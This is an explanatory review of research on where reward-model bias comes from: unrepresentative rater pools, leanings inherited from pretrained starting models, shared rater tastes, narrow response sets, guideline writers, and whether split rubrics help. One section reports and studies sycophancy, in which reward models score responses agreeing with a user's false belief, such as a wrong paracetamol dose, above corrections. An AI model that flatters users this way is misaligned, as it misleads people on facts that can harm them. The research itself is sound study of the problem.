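| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
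| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

(The paper's abstract gives the conservatives' figure for sensitivity, 27.9%, as their figure for emotional awareness.)

Only these seven of the 70 effects were significant. All seven have p-values of about 0.01 or less, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so most are probably real. Country had no significant effect on any criterion. Gender, politics and ethnicity did not significantly affect helpfulness, the criterion closest to ordinary preference data.

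Ali and colleagues trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated the training with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers' toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and their emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

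On average across the seven models, toxicity scores were 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

For comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untrained models, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised it by only 0.083, so the differences by politics and ethnicity are more than half as large as that effect.

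Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models trained on men's, and models trained on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity.

### Different values or a stronger signal?

Ali and colleagues conclude that the models had learned each group's values, but a simpler explanation may be that stricter raters provide a stronger training signal. In all three comparisons, the model with the better score had learned from the stricter group. Women called more responses toxic than men did. Liberals gave lower scores for emotional awareness than conservatives did, and White participants gave lower scores than Black participants did. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity and raised emotional awareness, so a weaker signal would leave a model closer to its starting point, with worse scores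 on both measures.

Leniency alone doesn't necessarily weaken the signal, because DPO learns from which of two responses scored higher. A rater who adds a point to every score leaves the order unchanged, unless the scores reach the top of the scale. Suppose a strict rater gives three responses 3, 4 and 5 for emotional awareness on a scale that stops at 5. A lenient rater with the same opinions who adds a point where possible would give 4, 5 and 5, so only two of the three pairs would still have a higher-scoring response.

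Another experiment in the same study shows that less detailed ratings can produce a difference of this size. The researchers reduced the five-point toxicity ratings to a yes-or-no scale, dropped the neutral ones, and trained the models again. Toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. The raters and their opinions were the same, but this gap of 0.044 is larger than the 0.035 gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings.

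Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, so men's ratings were not simply noisier. Black participants agreed with one another more than White participants did (0.44 compared with 0.35), but these figures are also for toxicity, while the models compared for those two groups learned from ratings of emotional awareness.

The choice of judge could also explain part of the result. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standard. If that standard is closer to liberals' view of emotional awareness, a model that had learned liberals' standards would score higher than one that had learned conservatives' equally well. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automated scores 85% of the time on average, but a check of that size could easily miss a small bias towards one group.

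A better test would be to have liberals and conservatives rate both models' answers. If each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, the models would have learned different values. If both groups preferred the same model, the difference would more likely come from a stronger signal in the ratings used to train it.

Chance differences between the two sets of ratings could also explain the result. The study had 138 Black participants, who rated five responses each, so their ratings could cover at most 690 of the 1,761 responses. An equal number of ratings from White participants would cover a different selection. All seven models learned from the same two sets, so their agreement does not rule out a quirk in one set. Training on several random groups of the same size would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

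The training method mattered more than the raters. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. With the same amount of data, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, lowered it by 0.020.

### Can neutral conversations transmit a country's opinions?

Raters' opinions could in principle influence a model even through conversations unrelated to those opinions. For example, American raters might prefer a style of answer that often appears alongside American views in the model's pretraining text, so that training on the style also shifts the model toward those views.

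Researchers have tested this idea with PRISM, whose participants came from many countries. They used only conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial topics. For each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico), they took about 600 pairs of responses, each made up of a participant's highest- and lowest-scored response. They then used DPO to train four copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, one for each country.

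The researchers compared each model's answers to international survey questions with the answers people in the four countries gave. All four models were closer to American and British opinion, with a similarity of about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, at 0.70 to 0.72. They were not reliably closer to the country that supplied their ratings. The American and British models matched their own country better than the average of the others by about 0.02, and the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs worse, by 0.033 and 0.016, but all four differences could be due to chance.

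Even the small advantage of the American and British models is not evidence of transfer, because every model was closer to American and British opinion. Comparing different models on the same country's opinions is more informative, and the British model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did.

The raters' country had a slight effect on the models' style. The American model's texts had more colons and a somewhat more varied vocabulary, and the British model's had more questions, but 19 of 22 style features showed no reliable difference. A classifier matched texts to the correct model 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

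This null result fits Ali and colleagues' finding that training changed the model only on the criterion the group had rated. But the test was weak because the model was very small and trained on few pairs. It also leaves open whether training on ratings of political or moral answers would make a model adopt the opinions expressed in them.

### Simulating an unbalanced pool

In a simulation, researchers know how groups of raters differ because they set the differences themselves. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, started with 3,000 tweets that many people had labeled as offensive or not. They imagined a population split evenly between lenient type A raters and strict type B raters. If a share $p$ of the original raters had called a tweet offensive, a type A rater would do so with probability $p-\beta$ and a type B rater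 with probability $p+\beta$, within the limits of 0 and 1. They tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.30.

They drew labels from these simulated raters and used them to train RoBERTa, a small language model that here classified tweets. A representative pool had six raters of each type per tweet. One skewed pool had six of type A and three of type B, and another had nine and three. In the most skewed pool, the expected share of "offensive" labels is

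$$0.75(p-\beta) + 0.25(p+\beta) = p - 0.5\beta,$$

so the labels understate offensiveness by up to 15 percentage points.

The main measure was the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of original raters who called it offensive. This gap was wider with the skewed pools than with the representative pool, and it grew as $\beta$ increased. But the F1 score, which measures how well the model sorts tweets into offensive and inoffensive, was about the same for all pools.

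The formula suggests why. Even at the largest $\beta$, the most skewed pool changes the majority label only for tweets that 50% to 65% of the population finds offensive. For nearly all other tweets, the probability changes but stays on the same side of 50%. The same could happen with a reward model. Standard benchmarks count how often it ranks the better response higher, so they could miss a skew that changes the size of the gaps between scores but not their order. But reinforcement learning responds to the size of those gaps.

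Eckman and colleagues also tested a correction called population-aligned instance replication (PAIR), which copies the labels of underrepresented raters until the pool matches the population. In the pool with six type A and three type B raters, they used each type B label twice. This brought the model's probabilities for offensive language close to those from the representative pool, at no extra labeling cost.

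Hate speech was much rarer in the data, and the repair helped there only on the tweets that divided the original raters most evenly. The simulation also assumes that the type B raters in the pool are typical of those in the population. Copying three unusual people's labels would only give their peculiarities more weight.

### Making a real pool more representative

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* varies the rater pool using real ratings from PRISM. The researchers used DPO to train Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on four versions of the data.

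| Version | Raters | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Everyone, weighted to resemble US adults | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 |
| Panel drawn by lottery to resemble US adults | 145 | 5,737 |

The lottery works like the ones used to select citizens' assemblies. It picks people at random but requires the panel to match the adult population, within limits, on seven traits such as age, religion and education. In the second version, each rater's weight is their chance of selection in that lottery.

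The researchers compared the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. They wrote 40 questions for each principle with the help of GPT-5.2, which also ranked the models' answers. For the largest model, the version trained on everyone lost to the panel version 61.8% of the time and to the weighted version 52.0% of the time. The four versions ranked in the same order at all three model sizes.

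The researchers attribute the improvement to better representation, but most of the panel's advantage probably has another source, such as the luck of the one panel they drew or the smaller dataset. They prove that training on a panel has the same objective, on average over all the panels the lottery could draw, as training on the weighted data. If representation explained the panel's advantage, the weighted version should have gained a similar amount. Both small datasets beat both large ones, and since every version had the same number of training steps, the panel's model went through each pair about 20 times instead of twice.

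The researchers checked part of this by training the panel's model for fewer steps, until its parameters had changed about as much as those of the model trained on everyone. The ranking of the versions stayed the same. A random panel of 145 people, not chosen to match the population, would be a better comparison because it would be as small as the original panel.

The 52.0% is a better guide to the effect of representation, but it doesn't isolate that effect either, because the weighting also changed how much influence prolific raters had. The unweighted version counted every comparison equally, while the weighted version gave raters who made more comparisons no more influence than others with the same chance of selection. The panel also matched the American public only in demographics, as just 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

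### Reading opinions from reward scores

Audits take finished reward models and look for patterns in their scores. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked whose opinions seven open reward models favor. The audit gave each model survey questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, together with each possible answer, and recorded the reward for every answer. A formula called softmax then turned the rewards into shares that add up to 100%:

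$$P(\text{answer } c) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}.$$

Suppose a question has the answers "a lot", "some" and "none", with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The model's "opinion" is then 67%, 24% and 9%, and suppose a group of people answered 40%, 40% and 20%. The alignment measure is based on how far the shares would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. Here it is 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match.

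The seven models tended to rank demographic groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Their agreement was highest for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), low for ethnicity (0.30) and almost absent for US citizenship (0.05). People with incomes below $30,000, people with a high-school education and Southerners were among the best matched, while Hindus, Buddhists and people who called themselves very liberal were among the worst.

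Alignment with respondents varied far more between models than between groups of respondents. On questions based on PRISM, models' alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

Some of this variation between models may come from the method. Reward models use different scales, and softmax is sensitive to scale, so a model can look unrepresentative just because its scores are spread far apart. If the three rewards in the example were 20, 10 and 0, the model would rank the answers in the same order, but its "opinion" would become almost 100% "a lot" and its alignment would fall to 0.60.

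Something other than values may also explain the ranking of groups. A model that scores all the answers similarly resembles a group whose members disagree with one another more than a group with firm shared views. This could be why both the very liberal and the very conservative rank near the bottom. Small groups' survey results are also less precise, which tends to make these groups look further from any model.

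Even if the ranking reflects values, the audit cannot show that they came from raters. The people surveyed did not provide the ratings used to train the reward models, and the audit has no information about the people who did. A match with low-income Southerners could arise because such people did the rating, because other raters shared their views, or because of something unrelated to raters, such as the leanings reward models inherit from the language models they start from. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train the same starting model on ratings from different, known groups.

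Elle also tested whether adding a description of a person to the prompt, such as a statement that the person was born female, would move the scores towards the opinions of that person's group. The effect was small, and most models matched the groups better without any description.

### Audits of stereotypes, dialect and identity

The direction of bias can vary between reward models and between tests. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models and examined five closely in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (first released as *Misaligned by Reward*). In one test, the model scores two possible next sentences for a short text, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it.

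Skywork-8B was close to neutral overall, preferring the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, but the rate varied by topic. It was 64% for gender, 58% for occupations, 43% for race and 40% for religion. Of the 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite.

A shared tendency like this could come from the raters, the starting models, or other features of the data. The language model family that a reward model was built on predicted its avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes better than its benchmark score did.

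Other audits keep the content the same and change the dialect or the person it is about. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared paired texts in White Mainstream English and African American Language and reported biases against the latter. They pointed out that unrepresentative sampling of raters can introduce such biases, but scores from finished models cannot show whether it did.

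*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a newer Skywork reward model gives the same response a higher score when the prompt concerns a white or male person. By itself, this would not affect a language model trained with GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, so a bonus given to all of them cancels out. The researchers are more concerned that the reward model favors answers tailored to the person's demographic group, since this rewards the language model for treating groups differently.

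Ghazaryan and Dönmez also have some indirect evidence about the role of preference data. In a test that changes only the pronoun in a sentence, Skywork-8B scored the male version higher than the female one in 73% of pairs. INF-ORM-70B, which was trained on a dataset derived from Skywork's, did so in only 53%, which is consistent with no preference, and two other models scored the female version higher more often. The researchers conclude that this kind of gender preference depends largely on the individual training run and is not a systematic property of preference data. But Skywork-8B and INF-ORM-70B also differ in size, and adding an instruction to complete the sentence reduced Skywork-8B's preference for the male version from 73% to 61%.

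## Which biases reach reward models without rater disagreement?

Reward models can pick up biases even when all the raters agree. They inherit leanings from the language models they are built on, and they learn any mistake or preference that nearly all raters share. The responses that raters compare and the instructions they follow can also skew the scores. The evidence is strongest for inheritance, because researchers trained reward models on identical preference data and still found different values in them. There is much less evidence about instructions.

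### Leanings inherited from the starting model

A reward model starts as a language model, so it has learned from a vast amount of text before it is trained on any ratings. Elle's audit of finished reward models could not separate the effect of that text from the effect of raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by training different starting models on the same ratings.

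Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In their method, exhaustive token search, the researchers ask a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and record its score for every token in the vocabulary. An earlier search covered ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. One developer had trained both kinds on the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored variants of "Freedom".

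To measure this difference, Christian and colleagues used a psychological word list that separates agency words, such as "success" and "capability", from communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships". They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models weren't just favoring familiar words.

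On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included more communion words than agency words in both groups, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models (5 versus 0) than for the Llama-based ones (3.67 versus 2.33). The groups also differed in model size, as three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion.

The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but leveled off about a third of the way through and never closed. Since both models learned from the same choices, the remaining gap cannot come from the raters.

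The developers of both starting models had already fine-tuned them, possibly with human ratings. But the versions from before fine-tuning showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words, so the split began in pre-training.

Christian and colleagues also compared the language models directly, by calculating the reward that would turn one into the other. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 is

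$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. This ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted the difference in log probability by the average of the two probabilities. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 20% and Llama gives it 60%, the weighted score is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.6) × ln 3, or about 0.44. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under one model and one in a billion under the other gets a score of almost zero. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

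More preference data weakens the inherited difference. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to mostly remove the gap between Llama and Gemma. HelpSteer3-Preference has a little over 40,000. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs. A Llama–Gemma gap also remained in two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, but the training method was designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write, which may have preserved its leanings too.

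Training on the ratings raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "families". This brought the two models closer together, but the starting model still affected each one's final scores.

One-word answers are a narrow test, since a high score for "Freedom" need not mean a high score for advice that favors independence over family. Earlier searches for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens found similar patterns, but those answers are still far shorter than ordinary responses. The controlled runs used small models and a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, which may preserve more of the starting model than full training would. The study compares reward models with one another, not with a target population, so it does not show which is more biased.

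An experiment by Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) seems to point the other way. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, they added "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of identical responses. Before preference training, different language models favored different identities. After training on posts from Reddit advice forums, where upvotes served as ratings, all of them tended to favor "woman", one of them in 90% of cases. When trained instead on Anthropic's data, which has machine-written responses, the models tended to favor responses with neither sentence. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the dataset.

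The two results are compatible, because models can come to favor the same side but differ in how strongly they favor it. To compare the influence of raters and starting models, researchers could train several starting models separately on each of several groups' ratings. If scores varied more between starting models than between groups, what a reward model inherits from its starting model would matter more than the makeup of the rater pool.

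### A political lean without preference ratings

Reward models can also develop a political lean when their training data contains nobody's preferences. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true answers above false ones. They used three model sizes and four datasets. The datasets covered scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions that language models tend to answer falsely, and simple facts written by language models.

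The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary preference data also leaned left.

The result is evidence that subjective ratings are not the only source of bias, because the labels in these datasets depended on facts, not taste. It does not show where the bias came from. Fulay and colleagues checked for political content, found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also tested whether false answers and right-leaning statements shared superficial wording, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model that used only short word sequences showed a lean similar to the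 reward models' on the dataset of facts written by language models, but no clear match on the other three.

Several explanations remain. The starting models may have associated left-leaning statements with truth during pre-training, or the datasets may contain stylistic patterns too subtle for the simple model to detect. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like established facts. Some left-leaning statements may also be more accurate, in which case scoring them higher would not be a bias. The lean was strong on climate change, where political positions often rest on factual claims, and it reversed on taxes.

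Later work makes inheritance more plausible but does not settle the question. Christian and colleagues show that a starting model's leanings can persist through reward training, but they did not test political statements. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models leaned right before fine-tuning and left afterwards, which simple inheritance does not explain. However, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that models often write incoherent text or fail to follow instructions before fine-tuning, so their politics are hard to measure at that stage.

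A useful test would be to swap the labels and train the reward models to prefer falsehoods. If they then scored right-leaning statements higher, they must have associated truth with the left. If they still scored left-leaning statements higher, the lean would have to come from something other than the labels.

### Tastes and errors that raters share

Suppose a user states that the daily limit for paracetamol is twelve tablets. One response agrees and the other corrects the mistake. If 90% of raters in every group prefer the agreeable response, two raters will make the same choice 82% of the time, and the fitted reward for the wrong dose will be 2.20 higher than the reward for the correction. Recruiting a more representative pool would change nothing, because the groups do not differ, and filters that drop high-disagreement pairs would keep this one.

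Detecting such an error requires comparing the raters' choice with the leaflet or with experts' judgments. Jha found cases in MultiPref where ordinary raters agreed on one choice and experts agreed on the opposite one.

Raters tend to prefer responses with lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train a popular set of reward models. When only one response had list-style formatting, it was labeled the better response 65.5% of the time. They then created pairs that differed mainly in formatting. Reward models favored the structured version in 89.5% of these pairs, and human majorities favored it about as often.

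A 65.5% preference among raters corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64. A reward model that adds 0.64 for structure would score the structured version higher every time if nothing else differed, so the rise from 65.5% to 89.5% need not mean that the models exaggerated the raters' taste. If most users also like lists, this preference is a bias only where it leads the model to favor a worse answer.

When only one response contained jargon, the label favored that response 54.4% of the time. But in the controlled pairs, the reward models favored jargon far more often than people did, and their preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Jargon may have been more common in answers that raters liked for other reasons, such as expertise. The reward models could then have learned to reward jargon even though raters did not want it, in which case neither rater disagreement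 nor a shared taste for jargon would explain the bias.

Controlled pairs help separate these explanations because they show whether people share the model's preference when little else differs. A successful fix is weaker evidence, because training pairs designed to counter a bias could reduce it wherever it came from. For example, when Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response contained extra jargon, the model's disagreement with human majorities fell by 17 percentage points.

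**Sycophancy.** Agreement with a user's false belief is a clearer case of bias, because the facts are checkable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when raters' choices lead to a reward for it. Let $P$ be the probability that raters prefer a particular agreeing response to a particular correcting one. The key quantity is the average log-odds over all such pairs:

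$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting responses if and only if $B$ is positive. Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses each win 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1%. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is −0.09, so correcting responses have the higher average reward.

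One study tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, it generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The responses that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made a sycophantic final answer more likely on those questions and less likely on the others.

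The study did not measure the raters, so some of these errors may have arisen because the reward model could not identify the right answer. However, Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of human preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Raters might find agreement more supportive or share the user's false belief.

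Shapira and colleagues suggest measuring how much shared beliefs matter by comparing raters who wrote the prompt themselves, as PRISM's participants did, with independent raters. They expect the first group to favor sycophantic answers more. If people from every background favored agreement equally in both conditions, the cause would be a general liking for supportive answers rather than the makeup of the rater pool.

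Dialect bias, the third case, is harder to interpret. Mire and colleagues used a program to translate 1,843 pairs from a standard benchmark into African American Language. The 17 reward models they tested picked the preferred response less often in the translated versions, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When the prompt was in African American Language, every model scored replies in White Mainstream English higher than replies in African American Language.

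Raters who look down on African American Language could produce this pattern, and if nearly all raters shared that prejudice, it wouldn't show up as disagreement. Another possible explanation is that the translations sound unnatural. Speakers of the dialect rated an earlier set of texts from the same translation method 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six reward models significantly favored White Mainstream English, nine favored African American Language, and two showed no clear preference. This test is also imperfect, because the texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt.

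Mire and colleagues suggest that part of the drop in accuracy comes from the scarcity of African American Language in preference data. To separate the effect of scarcity from that of prejudice, researchers could have speakers and non-speakers of the dialect rate the same human-written pairs, then train reward models on each group's ratings with different amounts of dialect text. If adding dialect text restored accuracy regardless of which group rated it, scarcity would be the better explanation.

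### The prompts and responses raters see

Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. If a grieving user asks for comfort and every response is secular, we cannot learn from the ratings that some people would have preferred a religious one. The choice of prompts has a similar effect, since a dataset with no questions about grief contains no ratings of how to answer them.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* measured how narrow a range of values language models' responses usually express. For everyday prompts, about 15,000 people in five countries chose between responses that the researchers had selected to express different values. People's choices varied widely within each country, but nearly all the English answers from 21 language models leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed. On average,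 a set of four answers from one model included a traditional answer 15% of the time. Asking the model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

The researchers then tested how a narrow choice of responses affects training. They kept the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o rate responses, always favoring a particular value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning on ordinary responses barely moved the models towards that value, and their answers beat those of the original models only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on the more varied responses won about 70–90% of the time. The rater's standard was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the responses.

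This experiment shows how response selection can block a preference from reaching a model, but not how much bias it causes in practice. GPT-4o also judged the final answers, and the researchers did not train a separate reward model.

Standard preference datasets seem to contain few pairs of responses that differ in values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that the chosen and rejected responses in two popular datasets differed mostly in style and rarely in their stance on issues such as immigration. They conclude that training on these preferences changes a model's stances very little. That conclusion is too strong for some topics. The share of supportive answers rose by 5 to 11 percentage points on abortion, depending on the training method, but by as much as 27 on climate change.

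Bhatia and colleagues also created pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. Training a model on these pairs with DPO shifted its stance on immigration by around 50 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model shifted it by no more than 2 points, probably because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

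If few response pairs in a dataset differ on a value, the ratings can do little to change a reward model's existing leaning on it. This may help explain why the difference between Llama and Gemma lasts so long. Researchers could compare the influence of responses and raters by having two groups of people rate the same two sets of responses to the same prompts. A skew that changed with the responses but not with the group would not be due to rater subjectivity.

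### The people who write the instructions

Instructions can lead raters to agree on a standard that few of them would have chosen themselves. The effect may be large. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on helpfulness ratings and another on harmlessness ratings, and the first preferred harmful responses far more often than the second. However, the two sets of ratings also came from different kinds of conversation, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

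*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* suggests that some raters also label responses according to what they believe their employer expects, even if the written instructions don't ask for it. The paper gives no data on how often this happens. If it is common, hiring raters with a wider range of political views would do little to change the ratings, because they would all be guessing at the same employer's wishes.

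A developer's values can also spread through example answers, without any raters. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. About 72% of the sampled answers on contested topics were neutral, and one model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral answers or refuse. Developers often build reward models from fine-tuned language models, so a choice made at one company could influence another company's reward model.

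To measure how much instructions influence ratings, researchers could randomly assign raters from several groups to different guidelines and have them all judge the same responses. If ratings changed with the guidelines in every group, the skew would reflect the guideline writers' values. If groups still differed under the same guidelines, the raters' own standards would also matter. Researchers could also tell some raters that the work was for a progressive charity and others that it was for a conservative one, to see how far raters adjust their answers to suit an employer.

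## Does separating checkable from judgment-heavy rubric items reduce the bias?

Separating checkable items from judgment-heavy ones can keep raters' tastes out of verdicts on facts, but those tastes still affect the rest of the score. If the pool has too few people who find brief answers cold, a separate item for tone will be skewed just as an overall preference would be. Splitting also gives whoever writes the rubric more decisions, such as which items to include and how much each one counts. Most of the evidence is about agreement between raters, which can rise without bias falling. No published experiment appears to have measured whether splitting narrows the gap between groups in a reward model.

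### From one verdict to a list of items

To build a split rubric, a developer breaks the question "which response is better?" into separate items and sorts them by whether and how they can be checked. Code can count words or run a program, a reference answer can show whether a dose is correct, and an expert can check claims that take training to assess. Raters judge the remaining items, such as tone, one at a time. The developer then weights each item and adds up the points. The total can serve directly as the reward or as a label for training a reward model.

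In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues used a language model to write rubrics for about 36,000 prompts. They divided the items into hard rules, which come from explicit requirements in the prompt, and principles, which describe broader qualities such as sound reasoning or consistent style. One prompt asks for a vivid description of a unique character in fewer than two paragraphs. The table's last column, which is not from *OpenRubrics*, shows what could settle each item.

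| Item | Type in OpenRubrics | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a vivid and unique character | Hard rule | Raters |
| Uses strong imagery and creative language | Hard rule | Raters |
| Has fewer than two paragraphs | Hard rule | Code |
| Uses sensory-rich language | Principle | Raters |
| Uses original expressions | Principle | Raters |
| Keeps a consistent tone | Principle | Raters |
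| Stays cohesive and focused | Principle | Raters |
| Avoids unnecessary elaboration | Principle | Raters |

Only one of the three hard rules is checkable. The user explicitly asked for strong imagery, for example, but careful readers can disagree about whether a response has it. Principles can be checkable too, since Liu and colleagues count factuality among them. A developer who wants to separate checkable items from matters of taste would therefore have to sort the items again.

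OpenRubrics uses a reward model, Rubric-RM, that reads the whole rubric and both responses and picks a winner, without checking any items with code or giving them numerical weights. For this prompt, it chose a one-paragraph response because the longer one broke the paragraph limit. Two other reward models of similar size chose the longer response, and one of them wrongly stated that both were within the limit.

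Here is how a full split could score the same two responses. Suppose the paragraph limit is worth 3 points and each of the other seven items is worth 1. Code gives the one-paragraph response 3 points and the longer one none. Group A likes brevity, and its members credit the one-paragraph response with six of the seven other items on average and the longer response with four. Members of group B credit them with three and six. If group A supplies 80% of the ratings, the one-paragraph response scores

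$$3 + 0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 3 = 8.4.$$

| Group A's share of ratings | One-paragraph response | Longer response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The one-paragraph response wins in both pools because it keeps to the limit. The pool's makeup still changes the gap between the two responses by 1.5 points, and all of that change comes from the items that raters judged. If the longer response had also kept to the limit, the gap would be 1.0 in the first pool and −0.5 in the second, so the winner would depend on the pool. Checking the paragraph limit with code protects that item from rater bias but doesn't correct the others.

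### What splitting can fix

The best argument for separating the items is that a rater's view of the tone can no longer affect the verdict on accuracy. Suppose some raters choose the kinder answer to the paracetamol question even though its dose is wrong. In an overall vote, their preference would count against the correct dose, and a pool with more such raters would reward accuracy less. If the dose has its own item, the leaflet determines the verdict regardless of who the raters are.

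Separate rubric items also show where raters disagree. A developer can do little with an overall vote of 60 to 40. But if nearly all raters agree on whether the tone is consistent and split evenly on whether the response elaborates unnecessarily, the developer can recruit more raters for the elaboration item or compare how different groups answered it.

When items are on the same form, raters' judgments of one may still influence their judgments of another. In HelpSteer2, for example, raters' overall impressions could partly explain why correctness and helpfulness scores were closely correlated.

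LLM judges seem to have this problem. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used InfoBench, a dataset in which experts answered several yes-or-no questions about whether each response followed its instructions. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two sets of scores give the same order. GPT-4o's tau with the experts was 0.464 when it answered each question separately, but only 0.167 when it answered them all together, because it answered "yes" far too often. Results for a Llama model were almost the same.

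Better instructions can also make raters more consistent, on preference as well as on checkable questions such as correctness. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images and text, had raters judge whether each response was correct separately from which one they preferred. With refined instructions, the share of unanimous correctness judgments rose from 61% to 75%. The share of preference judgments on which raters did not contradict one another rose by a similar amount, from 63% to 75%.

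Splitting a judgment-heavy question into several smaller ones may barely change the result. For *SpeechCritic* (2026), a model that judges speech, people compared samples on five perceptual qualities and overall. Adding up the votes on the five qualities predicted 93.0% of the overall choices in English–Japanese comparisons and 82.6% in English–Spanish ones, where raters agreed less. A sum that nearly reproduces the overall preference will also reproduce most of any bias in it.

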